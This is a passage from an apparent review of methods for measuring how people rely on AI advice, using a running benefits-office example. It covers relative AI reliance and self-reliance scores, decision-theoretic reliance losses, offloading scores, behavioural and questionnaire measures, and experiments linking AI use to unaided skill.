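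If the office knows which recommendations were wrong, it can compare each reviewer's times on those claims with her times on the rest. This controls for reading speed but not for difficulty, since an AI probably errs more often on complicated claims, which take everyone longer. To show that a reviewer slowed down because she had noticed a mistake, the office would need to compare her times with those on equally complicated claims where the AI was right.

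### Adding a first judgment: RAIR and RSR

Researchers usually collect more than an ordinary log contains. They know the right answer to each case, and they ask for a person's own judgment before showing the AI's advice. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) proposed using this information to measure reliance in two dimensions, because a person should follow the AI when it is right and rely on herself when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed the idea into two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes them out as ratios of counts:

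RAIR = cases first wrong, AI right, finally right ÷ all cases first wrong, AI right

RSR = cases first right, AI wrong, finally right ÷ all cases first right, AI wrong

Suppose a reviewer's first judgment is right on 70 per cent of claims and the AI is right on 90 per cent. Assume also that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is. Over 1,000 yes/no claims, the log might look like this:

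| First judgment | AI | Claims | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 | 630 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | 270 | 189 | 81 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Her RAIR is 189/270, or 0.70, and her RSR is 42/70, or 0.60. Both scores exclude the 660 claims on which she and the AI agreed from the start. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers leave such cases out because agreement alone doesn't show reliance.

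She ends up with 861 right decisions, more than the 700 she would have had from her first judgments but fewer than the AI's 900. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), Schemmer and colleagues' framework defines reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. By that standard her reliance is not appropriate, although her RAIR of 0.70 and RSR of 0.60 might look respectable.

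Neither score measures how well she would decide claims alone. RSR counts only claims on which her first judgment was right, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Someone whose first judgment is right 95 per cent of the time and someone who is right 55 per cent of the time can both have an RSR of 0.60. The office should look for evidence of independent capability in the log's record of her first judgments, 700 of which were right.

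In this example, the detection rate is first-judgment accuracy multiplied by RSR, or 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. This equation holds for yes/no tasks with independent errors, if the reviewer never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her. The same detection rate could come from a reviewer whose first judgment is right 84 per cent of the time but who drops half of her correct answers when the AI gives wrong advice, or from one who is right only 52.5 per cent of the time but keeps 80 per cent of her correct answers in that situation. The first reviewer may need encouragement to trust her own judgment and the second needs to learn the benefit rules, but an office that knew only the detection rate would have no reason to treat them differently.

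### When giving way is the best policy

A reviewer can have an RSR of zero and still be making the best use of what she knows. When the reviewer in the example disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in 270 of 340 cases, or 79 per cent. If nothing in the files helps her recognise the other 70, she should switch to the AI's answer every time. She would then decide 900 claims correctly instead of 861, with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. She would provide no check on the AI, but her RSR of zero would not show that her own judgment had deteriorated.

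In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Doing this requires both a sensible overall level of reliance and the ability to tell individual cases apart, and the definition mixes the two. They instead define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and has to choose between the person's answer and the AI's.

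Applied to the 1,000 claims, the method might work as follows. Suppose, generously, that the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement.

1. The ideal decision-maker gets 970 claims right. The other 30 are lost because the reviewer and the AI were both wrong.
2. The reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 217 of the 340 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to switch exactly 217 times would do so only where the AI was right, and would get 917 claims right.
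3. The reviewer got 861. Of the 109 claims that separate her from the ideal, she lost 53 by switching too rarely and 56 by switching on the wrong claims.

Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a fraction of the most that combining the two sources could add. Here that maximum is 70 claims, the difference between 970 and the AI's 900. Training that persuades the reviewer to trust the AI more might reduce the reliance loss, but it would not teach her to recognise the AI's mistakes.

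Guo and colleagues' framework also takes account of how bad each choice was. If the reviewer and the AI were about equally likely to be right, little was at stake, but the usual scores give a wrong choice there the same weight as a decision to ignore advice that was almost certainly correct. The framework is difficult to apply in practice because somebody has to work out what an ideal decision-maker could have known from each file. Guo and colleagues do this for published experiments, where the design is known, but a benefits office would find it much harder.

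### The same name for different scores

Anyone who compares published results on over-reliance needs to check the denominators. Some researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and takes the share of wrong recommendations among these to which the person switched. A review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, gives a formula that divides the number of right answers abandoned for wrong advice by all initial disagreements. Under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, has the same variety of definitions. The log of 1,000 claims yields these values:

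| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, all wrong recommendations | 58/100 | 58% |
| Over-reliance, *Adjust for Trust* | 28/70 | 40% |
| Over-reliance, Raees and Papangelis | 28/340 | 8% |
| Under-reliance, all correct recommendations | 81/900 | 9% |
| Under-reliance, *Adjust for Trust* | 81/270 | 30% |
| Under-reliance, Raees and Papangelis | 81/340 | 24% |
| Agreement fraction | 877/1,000 | 88% |
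| Switch fraction | 217/340 | 64% |

The reviewer's main fault is over-reliance by the broadest definition, but under-reliance by Raees and Papangelis's formula. The agreement and switch fractions don't resolve this disagreement, because neither depends on which answers were correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

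The same is true of weight of advice, a score for tasks where the answer is a number. Eckhardt and colleagues give it as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer first estimates that a claimant is owed £200 a week, the AI recommends £300 and she settles on £250, the weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the AI's figure. It would be 0.5 whatever the claimant was actually owed. The weight becomes unstable when her first estimate is close to the AI's recommendation. If she had started at £299, then noticed a deduction and settled on £290, the weight would have been −9.

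Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and found that researchers disagree about what it means as well as how to calculate it. Ten studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, comparing the final decision with the AI's advice and ignoring the person's first judgment. Another ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, using RAIR and RSR. Two took a dominance view, assessing whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

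These views can describe the same behaviour quite differently. When a person is first wrong and then adopts correct advice, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and beneficial over-reliance under the dominance view. When the person and the AI are both wrong and she keeps the shared answer, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, while the appropriateness view excludes the case. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of how people respond to advice, but less so for an office that wants to know how many of the AI's errors got through, since 30 of the 58 in the example were of this kind.

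### Too few cases to score

RSR is calculated from claims that the reviewer first got right and the AI got wrong, and an accurate AI produces few of them. If the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent, the share of such claims is the reviewer's accuracy multiplied by the AI's error rate. For a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time, that is 7 claims in every 100 when the AI is 90 per cent accurate, and 1.4 when it is 98 per cent accurate.

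With seven eligible claims, a single lapse lowers her RSR by 14 percentage points. With an average of 1.4 eligible claims per 100, about one reviewer in four would have none in her 100, and so no RSR. To collect 50 eligible claims, she would have to decide about 700 with the less accurate AI and almost 3,600 with the better one, which would take 18 weeks at 200 claims a week. RAIR has too few cases for the best reviewers. If a reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time, there are fewer than five claims in 100 on which correct advice could have changed her mind.

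The reviewer's errors and the AI's are probably not independent, because a confusing file can mislead both. If the reviewer were right on only half of the claims that the AI gets wrong, the 7 in 100 would fall to 5. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which each participant saw only five cases with misleading advice. Participants' first answers were right on about 51 per cent of these cases, so one person's RSR typically rested on two or three decisions. A person whose first answers were wrong on all five had no RSR, so the average leaves out some of the people who did worst on those cases.

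These small numbers matter a great deal to a manager who wants to know which of eight reviewers needs retraining, but much less to a researcher who averages over several hundred people to compare two interfaces.

Researchers can also get more eligible cases by using a less accurate AI. *Adjust for Trust* gave people sequences of 30 problems with assistants that were right 71 or 64 per cent of the time. Someone who was right on 70 per cent of the problems would have about six to eight eligible cases, again assuming independent errors. But Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Dunning and colleagues in which participants tended to rely too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI. A person who resists the mistakes of an AI that is wrong a third of the time may therefore miss those of one that is wrong once in fifty decisions. Seeding errors into the work of an accurate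 system would be closer to the conditions the office cares about.

### Asking first may change the answer

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice. Few workplaces are likely to do this unless someone insists. Schoeffer and colleagues study the more common arrangement, in which people see the case and the recommendation together, partly because asking for a first judgment may change the final decision.

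One danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first answer. A reviewer who has just typed "refuse" may not want to contradict herself. She will then keep more right answers when the advice is wrong, but also more wrong answers when the advice is right. Her RSR will rise and her RAIR will fall, though she is no better at benefit law than before the prompt appeared.

The prompt may also make her a better reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists an independent judgment before the recommendation among the known remedies for poor oversight. If the remedy works, the scores reflect her improved work, which is fine as long as the prompt stays. If the office collects first judgments for a month and then switches the prompt off to save time, that month's scores may overstate how well she reviews for the rest of the year.

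Low effort could also distort the scores. Suppose a reviewer who can get 70 per cent of claims right takes care over 600 of them and guesses on the other 400 with even odds, planning to leave those to the AI. Only about 620 of her first judgments will be right, instead of 700. She will also give up her guesses readily when the AI disagrees, which raises her RAIR. The office would mistake her low effort for weaker ability and a readiness to learn from advice.

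These effects can push the scores in opposite directions, so the office can't correct for them with a standard adjustment. It could ask for first judgments on a random half of the claims and compare the accuracy of final decisions in the two halves, which would at least show whether the prompt affects the outcome. Another approach is to infer reliance without the prompt. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a cognitive model that Tejeda and colleagues built for this purpose, testing its predictions in experiments on classifying images. People in such a study can work normally, but what they would have decided alone has to be estimated, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the model.

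The participants in the reviewed studies were also unlike benefits reviewers. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, on tasks that included classifying birds and solving mazes. Seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis found that about 45 per cent of the studies gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. RSR would fall when a crowd worker drops a guess about a bird because an AI disagrees, which is probably sensible, and also when a reviewer drops a correct decision of a kind she has made for ten years, which is a more serious problem. Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies measure isolated interactions and few measure whether people lose their skills. The research behind these scores is therefore mainly about how newcomers respond to AI advice, and is a weak basis for judging whether experienced staff could manage without AI advice.

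### Better decisions without better judgment

Better final accuracy does not necessarily mean that people have become better judges of the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that reliance and decision quality should be measured separately. In their hypothetical case, an AI is right 70 per cent of the time. People accept half of its recommendations but can't tell the correct ones from the wrong ones, so they are right half the time.

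Two kinds of explanation are then added to the advice, each for a different group. One group accepts only 30 per cent of the recommendations, all of them correct. The other accepts 90 per cent, and the 10 per cent it rejects are also all correct. Accuracy rises to 60 per cent in both groups, but the first has become much too sceptical, though it never accepts bad advice, while the second has simply become more compliant and accepts all the AI's mistakes.

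To separate such cases, Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, based on where a person's accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible at their acceptance rate. The sceptical group scores 1 and the compliant group scores 0. Reviewer A would score 0.80 and reviewer B 0.18. But a perfect score means only that a person was as accurate as possible at their acceptance rate, and the sceptical group would have made better decisions by accepting everything.

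Real experiments show a milder version of the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The improvement came from people following correct advice more often, and the paper warns against taking it as evidence that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

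A benefits office that introduced such explanations could truthfully report that its reviewers relied on the AI more appropriately. If the reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes, the office should report their detection rate separately, along with the number of wrong recommendations used to calculate it.

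## Measures taken from conversations, screen recordings and questionnaires

The scores in the last section require a recommendation that someone can accept or reject, and a lot of work with AI doesn't produce one. When the benefits reviewer writes a difficult letter with a chatbot, she might ask it to explain a rule about savings, ask again because the answer is vague, get a three-paragraph draft, keep the second paragraph and rewrite the others. Nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR for this letter, because she never gave a first answer, the chatbot never made a recommendation she could accept or reject as a whole, and several different letters would have been acceptable.

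If the office counted how many of the chatbot's sentences survive in the letter, it would learn little about who did the thinking. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a programmer who asks an AI to do an entire task with one who breaks the task up, asks for help with the parts and checks each of them. Both may finish with similar code. Errors in the finished work are also hard to trace back to the exchange that caused them, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how people work with AI by recording their screens, classifying their conversations or giving them questionnaires.

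### The offloading score

Padmakumar and colleagues estimate how much of a task someone has handed to AI. Their method has four steps:

1. Software records mouse and keyboard actions and takes screenshots. AI models turn the recording into a list of n steps, such as editing a page's layout or asking the AI for a plan.
2. A language model picks out the steps in which the person used AI.
3. For each of these, the model writes the steps that an average user would have needed to reach the same sub-goal without AI.
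4. Substituting these for the AI-assisted steps gives an imaginary workflow of m steps. The score is the share of those steps that the person saved:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a developer builds a small web page in seven steps and uses AI in two of them. The model replaces one of the two with four unaided steps and the other with three, so the imaginary workflow has 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 steps. The score is (12 − 7)/12, or 0.42. If the model had described the same unaided work in twice as much detail, using eight and six steps instead of four and three, the imaginary workflow would have 19 steps and the score would be 0.63.

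The model has instructions to match the level of detail in the surrounding steps, but these leave it a lot of room. In one example from Padmakumar and colleagues, a developer accepted a batch of AI changes that made a page work on small screens. The model replaced this one step with nine, including running the project's tests and writing a description of the changes. If the developer ran the tests later anyway, the imaginary workflow contains them twice. If the developer never ran them, the score counts a skipped check as work that the AI took over.

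The score also leaves out the person's own ability, because the imaginary steps are those of an average user. An expert who could have written the code in three steps and a novice who couldn't have written it at all would get the same score if their recordings matched. Padmakumar and colleagues chose this approach so the method wouldn't need a long record of each person's habits, and they list it as a limitation. They set out to measure reliance, and the formula doesn't support an employer who treats a high score as a sign of weak skill.

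### Are the imaginary steps realistic?

Twenty of the developers in the study each rated five of the model's replacements for their own work, using a five-point scale for whether each was a reasonable way to reach the same sub-goal. More than 60 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 15 per cent were 1 or 2. The paper also reports that over 85 per cent were plausible, but this includes the neutral ratings of 3. These results are fairly good for the content of the steps, but the score depends on the number of steps. A developer could agree that nine steps describe a sensible way to fix a page and still think of the job as having four.

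Another check compared the model's imaginary workflows with recordings of people doing four short software tasks. The workflows resembled recordings of the same task more than recordings of the other tasks. This is an easy test to pass, because it shows only that the model wrote about the right task.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tested whether the score falls when people use AI less. When they replaced 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the AI-assisted steps with the imaginary unaided ones, the average score fell by 6.9, 9.0 and 12.9 per cent. But the formula more or less guarantees a fall, because adding unaided steps to the recording raises n while m stays about the same.

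### What the time-pressure experiment shows

The main evidence for the score comes from an experiment with 40 experienced freelance developers. Each built one of four small web applications, using any AI tools they liked. Half had up to one hour and half had up to four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

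| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps with AI help | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of code from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-rated mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Padmakumar and colleagues emphasise that the offloading score distinguished the groups while the usual measures did not. This favours the score less than it seems to, because the share of code from AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and two p-values on either side of 0.05 don't by themselves show that one measure is better than another. The share of steps with AI help, which the paper reports as a summary statistic, also distinguished the groups, and it can be calculated without imagining any steps.

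The imaginary steps may still capture something that a simple count of AI-assisted steps would miss. The two groups used AI in about the same number of steps, averaging 17 with one hour and 18 with four. But the average scores imply that each AI-assisted step replaced roughly eight unaided steps in the one-hour group and roughly five in the four-hour group. The developers with one hour seem to have handed over bigger pieces of work each time.

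However, the experiment is evidence against treating the offloading score as a measure of capability. The researchers randomly assigned developers to the time limits, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled, yet their average scores differed by 0.14. A deadline can therefore raise someone's score by about half without changing what the person can do alone. If a reviewer's score rose from 0.31 to 0.45 over a year, her office should look at her caseload before questioning her skill.

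### Offloading and understanding

After the task, the developers answered ten questions about how their own application worked. If heavy offloading leaves people with a poor grasp of what they made, those with higher offloading scores should have remembered less. The correlation was −0.145. With 40 people, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.17, so the result is compatible with a moderate negative relationship, no relationship or a slight positive one. The strongest of the simpler measures had nearly the same correlation, −0.101.

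Padmakumar and colleagues then set aside a cluster of 11 developers who had fairly high offloading scores and good recall, and found a correlation of −0.440 among the rest. But removing people who are high on both measures pushes any correlation downwards. If two scores are unrelated and each follows a normal curve, dropping everyone who is above average on both, about a quarter of the group, leaves a correlation of about −0.30. The two published correlations also may not be comparable, because the chart caption for the first describes recall as pass or fail, while the second uses each developer's average mark.

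The paper uses the steeper relationship to suggest a level of offloading above which an employer might call someone overreliant. To apply that level to a new developer, the employer would need to know whether she belongs with the 11 who were set aside. Whether she does depends partly on how well she understands her code, which is what the score was supposed to predict.

There may be a real difference between the groups. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan, so they may have been learning. In the group with high offloading and poor recall, four of seven survey responses came from people who said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. Two developers with low scores told interviewers that they hadn't known how to use the tools effectively. The numbers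 are small and the developers were describing themselves, but their answers make it harder to infer skill from offloading, because some of the heaviest users said they already had the skill and some of the lightest were unfamiliar with AI.

Recalling one's own code is also different from being able to write it. The study had no task without AI, so it can't show whether developers with high scores would have struggled alone.

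### Behaviour that goes with missed errors

Liu and colleagues had a better outcome measure because they planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers. They asked 77 participants from two universities to use the chatbot to rank items for survival in an emergency, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of three seconds or more. The researchers measured overreliance by how much the misinformation influenced each participant's final answers, then grouped similar sequences of actions to see which were associated with overreliance.

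They identified five patterns. People who let more misinformation through often copied and pasted whole sections, skipped the initial reading of the task, kept returning to the chatbot's answers and moved around the page coarsely. Some hesitated over a false claim and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the claim. People who let less through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted.

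These patterns are more relevant to oversight than the offloading score because the researchers checked them against planted errors. If copying whole sections goes with missing errors, a benefits office might use it to decide whose letters to inspect first. Judging reviewers by it would be risky. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits short enough that they would need its help, so some of the copying may reflect the instructions. Copying is also harmless when the text is right.

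Padmakumar and colleagues class a follow-up question about a doubtful answer as pushback, a sign that the person is evaluating the AI, but Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour among people who went on to accept the misinformation. Counting challenges to the AI would therefore score users who accept a false answer after questioning it the same as users who reject it. The offloading score may even penalise users who challenge the AI, since the AI-assisted steps that involved debugging or pushback had the longest imaginary replacements.

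Missing a planted error doesn't prove that a person's unaided skill is weak, just as following an AI's wrong suggestions didn't prove it for the radiologists. The quiz included a round without the chatbot, but the researchers checked the patterns against the planted misinformation.

### How students ask and what they do with the answer

How a student asks an AI for help may be as revealing as how she uses the answer, and *RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies both. A student asks passively if she only signals that she needs help, for example by pasting the assignment into the chat. She asks actively if she specifies what she needs, and constructively if she also decides what form the help should take, such as a hint instead of a solution. Her use of the answer can likewise be passive (copying it), active (analysing or customising it) or constructive (adapting it or building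 something of her own from it). Combining the two classifications gives nine patterns.

The researchers applied this scheme to 79 students on a web programming course, who had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application with a chatbot. They divided the logs into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. In 44 per cent of the segments, students were passive both in how they asked and in how they used the answer. In 46 per cent, the two behaviours fell into different categories, so classifying the questions alone would have missed the difference. One student, for example, kept pasting in the instructions but then wrote the code independently.

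If these patterns indicated capability, students should have behaved differently when they already knew the material. Jin and colleagues tested the students beforehand, with one question for each piece of knowledge, and found no significant difference in patterns between the central topics students had already learned and those they hadn't. The test was too short to be conclusive, but it appears that a teacher who saw a student paste in an instruction and copy the answer couldn't have told whether the student needed the help.

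The students took the same ten-question test again after the activity, and the average score rose from 6 to 9. The researchers tested whether the frequency of each pattern predicted the second score, allowing for the first. For the pattern that looks most like dependence, passive on both counts, the estimated effect was −0.017 points per segment, with an interval from −0.207 to 0.173. Asking a specific question and then copying the answer went with lower scores (−0.615), while asking passively and then adapting the answer went with higher ones (0.371). After an ordinary correction for testing nine patterns, only the association with lower scores would remain statistically significant.

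Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong statistical evidence linking the patterns to learning. The average score of 9 out of 10 left little room for students to differ. The researchers also excluded 11 logs in which students had copied code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot, and some of those students may have been among the most dependent.

The scheme also treats reading an explanation and moving on as passive, whether the student understood it at once or had stopped paying attention.

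### When a model does the rating

People can label 427 segments by hand, but not the conversations of a large workforce. Jin and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could do it, using 150 segments that people had already labelled. At best, the models matched the human labels in 72 per cent of cases for how students asked and 63 per cent for how they used the answer. In their final round, the human raters had agreed with each other in about 84 and 72 per cent of cases respectively, so part of the difficulty is that the categories are hard to apply.

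The models did better at detecting passive behaviour. Their best F1 scores were 0.81 for asking and 0.76 for using the answer. F1 combines the share of passive cases that a model finds with the share of its passive labels that are right. Jin and colleagues consider this promising for software that steps in when a student relies too heavily on the chatbot. A wrong label there might lead to an unnecessary hint, but the same error rate would be much more serious in a judgment about a person. The students who used the chatbot had about six segments each, so if labels are right 63 per cent of the time, a teacher should expect about two mistakes per student. If errors on the two labels were independent, the model would get both right in fewer than half of the segments.

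Collecting more conversations would reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of consistent ones. If a model labels short questions as passive, a student who knows what she wants and asks for it in four words would look dependent no matter how many conversations the teacher collected.

Padmakumar and colleagues also used a model to classify what people handed over to the AI and how they used its output. The model matched human labels on 80 and 81 per cent of 100 examples. Two other models matched between 63 and 76 per cent, so the choice of model matters. The researchers picked the best of the three using the same examples, so its reported accuracy is probably slightly too high.

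Their figures for agreement between people contain an error of some kind. They report that human raters agreed on 78 per cent of one set of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.803, and on 84 per cent of the other, with a kappa of 0.854. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It can never be higher than the observed agreement, so these pairs of numbers can't both be right if they describe the same labels.

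A model also marked the developers' answers about their own code, which matters more because those marks are the outcome in the recall analysis. The paper names one model as the marker in the main text and a smaller one in the appendix, and it reports no comparison with human marks. The model received only a few extracts from each project, selected by software that matched words, and was instructed to prefer the lower mark when in doubt. A developer who correctly described code outside the extracts could have lost marks. Random errors of this sort would weaken any correlation between offloading and recall, and may be one reason it was so small.

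Even high agreement with human raters is a limited check on a classifier. Padmakumar and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on disempowerment patterns in real-world use of language models. If a classifier flags a conversation in which someone asks a chatbot to decide whether she should leave her job, human readers can confirm that the label fits the text, but not whether she followed the advice, had already made up her mind or could have thought the decision through alone. Validating the classifier as a measure of lost judgment would require information about her from outside the conversation.

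### Asking people how they rely on AI

People have some of that information about themselves, and a questionnaire is an easy way to collect it. But their descriptions of their habits can differ from their behaviour. In the programming course, most students said they were cautious about relying on AI and limited their use of it, and only two of 91 reported having no particular strategy. Yet the most common pattern in the logs was passive asking followed by passive use. Some students may have followed a strategy that looked passive, or found it hard to do what they intended in a 20-minute task. Several told Jin and colleagues that they had trouble working out what to ask.

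In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) developed the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, a questionnaire in which students rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 7. It covers four types of reliance: strategic (deliberate and critical use), instrumental (handing over surface tasks such as editing), dependent (handing over the ideas and arguments too) and dialogic (developing a text in conversation with the AI). The researchers gave it to 382 undergraduates at an American university and interviewed 14 of them about how their answers compared with what they did.

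The scale does well on several standard tests. Responses to the statements within each type are reasonably consistent, and dependent reliance is distinct from critical evaluation. The scale also shows measurement invariance across gender, between science and other students, and between students whose parents had and hadn't been to university, which makes it fairer to compare those groups' average scores. Most of the other scales that Hossain and Nawmi review lack such evidence.

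None of this shows that a student with a high dependent score writes badly without AI. Hossain and Nawmi compared the scale with students' answers to other questions, including a short measure of AI literacy and a set of statements about writing. Each writing statement began with "I use generative AI tools to" and named a benefit, such as clarity or originality. The researchers explain that these statements measure the benefits students believe they get from AI, not the quality of their writing. They expected dependent students to report high confidence with AI, and strategic students to report fewer benefits because they hold back from using it.

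The questionnaire and the statements about writing also share a method, so a student who likes AI may agree with statements in both. Campbell and Fiske raised this problem of shared methods. A supervised essay written without AI would be a much better test of whether dependent students had lost the ability to write.

For part of the analysis, Hossain and Nawmi sorted the 382 students by their highest score, and only 17 came out as mainly dependent, against 131 as strategic. These counts may be accurate, but a student can report that she accepts text uncritically only if she notices it and is willing to admit it. Hossain and Nawmi do not propose a cut-off for diagnosing individual students, which seems wise.

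An earlier scale by Hou and colleagues avoids one of these problems by asking about concrete behaviour, such as copying the task into the chatbot and adopting its output without major changes. People can probably report such behaviour more accurately than how critically they think. According to Hossain and Nawmi, Hou and colleagues also compared answers with chat histories, but only for students with high scores, so they could not tell whether low scorers had described themselves accurately.

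Questions about trust are even further from capability. They measure an attitude, which can differ from how much someone relies on a tool. For example, a person with a deadline in an hour may use a tool she distrusts. Among the 40 developers in the offloading study, trust in AI correlated only −0.07 with the offloading score. However, 35 of them rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the correlation may be weak because the ratings varied so little. The offloading score correlated more strongly, at −0.37, with how much of the project developers felt was their own work.

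### Falling confidence and falling skill

Some researchers ask people directly whether they could still do the work. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent, while the share who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0 to 72.7 per cent. The share who felt able to check the answers to such problems rose from 85.7 to 91.4 per cent, then fell to 68.1 per cent.

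Hümmer and colleagues describe this as a decline in confidence, but then write of "stagnant or declining verification capabilities". They cannot infer a change in capability from a change in confidence, because, as they state in their methods section, they never independently tested how well anyone could check an answer.

It isn't clear that confidence fell either. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between surveys. Students made up 43 per cent of the first group and 61 per cent of the third. The researchers ran no significance tests. The percentages for checking difficult problems correspond to 18 of 21 people in the first survey and 15 of 22 in the third. If these were separate random samples, the 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a fall of about 42 points to a rise of about 7.

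Even a real fall in confidence could be an improvement, because overconfident people would judge themselves more accurately if they became less sure. On the hardest of four test problems in the third survey, 93.8 per cent of those who gave an opinion on their AI-assisted answer thought it was correct, but only 47.8 per cent of participants got the problem right. Suppose a reviewer says she could check 90 per cent of difficult claims when she can really check 65 per cent. If a year of catching the AI's mistakes, and missing a few, lowers her estimate to 70 per cent, she has become less confident without losing any skill.

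The accuracy figures don't show a loss of skill over time. The paper's headline decline, from 95.2 to 47.8 per cent, is between the easiest problem and the hardest, not between the first survey and the last. Participants could also use ChatGPT, so the figures don't measure what they could do alone. Hümmer and colleagues suggest giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions in future studies to see whether they find the errors. This would directly test how well people check AI solutions, and comparing the results with each person's confidence would show whether the people who had lost confidence were the ones who had lost skill.

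## Evidence on whether the indicators track unaided performance

To find out whether an indicator reflects independent capability, researchers need a record of how each person worked with the AI and a score for how well the same person did without it. Most research has only one of the two. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage logs cover AI use on a very large scale but don't record whether anyone is becoming more skilled, while controlled experiments can measure skill but not on that scale.

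The offloading score partly meets this standard, but it was only weakly related to how well developers recalled their own code. A few other studies come closer to meeting it, though most of them share a problem that affects how to interpret all their results.

### Why struggling students send more messages

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on what students learn. The stronger half of a class averages 80 on the exam and sends 20 messages each during the term. The weaker half averages 60 and sends 100 messages each, because they get stuck more often. Exam scores are then 25 points lower for every 100 extra messages. The same pattern could appear if all the students had started out equal and the chatbot had kept its heaviest users from learning.

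The message count can help a teacher predict who will do badly in the exam, whether or not the chatbot causes the low scores. But if the chatbot isn't causing them, taking it away won't raise them. The count also stops being a useful predictor once students have other reasons to send messages. If the school requires everyone to discuss each assignment with the chatbot, strong students will send more messages even though their ability hasn't changed.

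Researchers usually deal with this by comparing students who had the same score on an earlier test. That helps, but a single test measures ability imperfectly, so some of the original difference in ability remains. Randomly deciding who gets the AI is better, because the groups then start out alike on average. But this only solves the problem for access, because people who have the AI still choose how much to use it and what for, and indicators record those choices.

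### Chatbot messages and exam scores

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 undergraduates on a course in mathematical proof. The researchers randomly chose about half of the students to get two AI tools after the first midterm exam, and the rest got them after the second. One tool was a chatbot that took any mathematics question, and the other commented only on proofs the students had already attempted. Nobody could use AI in the exams.

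When only the first group had access to the AI tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework scores. On the next exam it scored 2.47 points lower, after adjusting for previous exam scores, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. Because access was assigned at random, this is fairly good evidence that the higher homework scores with AI did not reflect better unaided performance.

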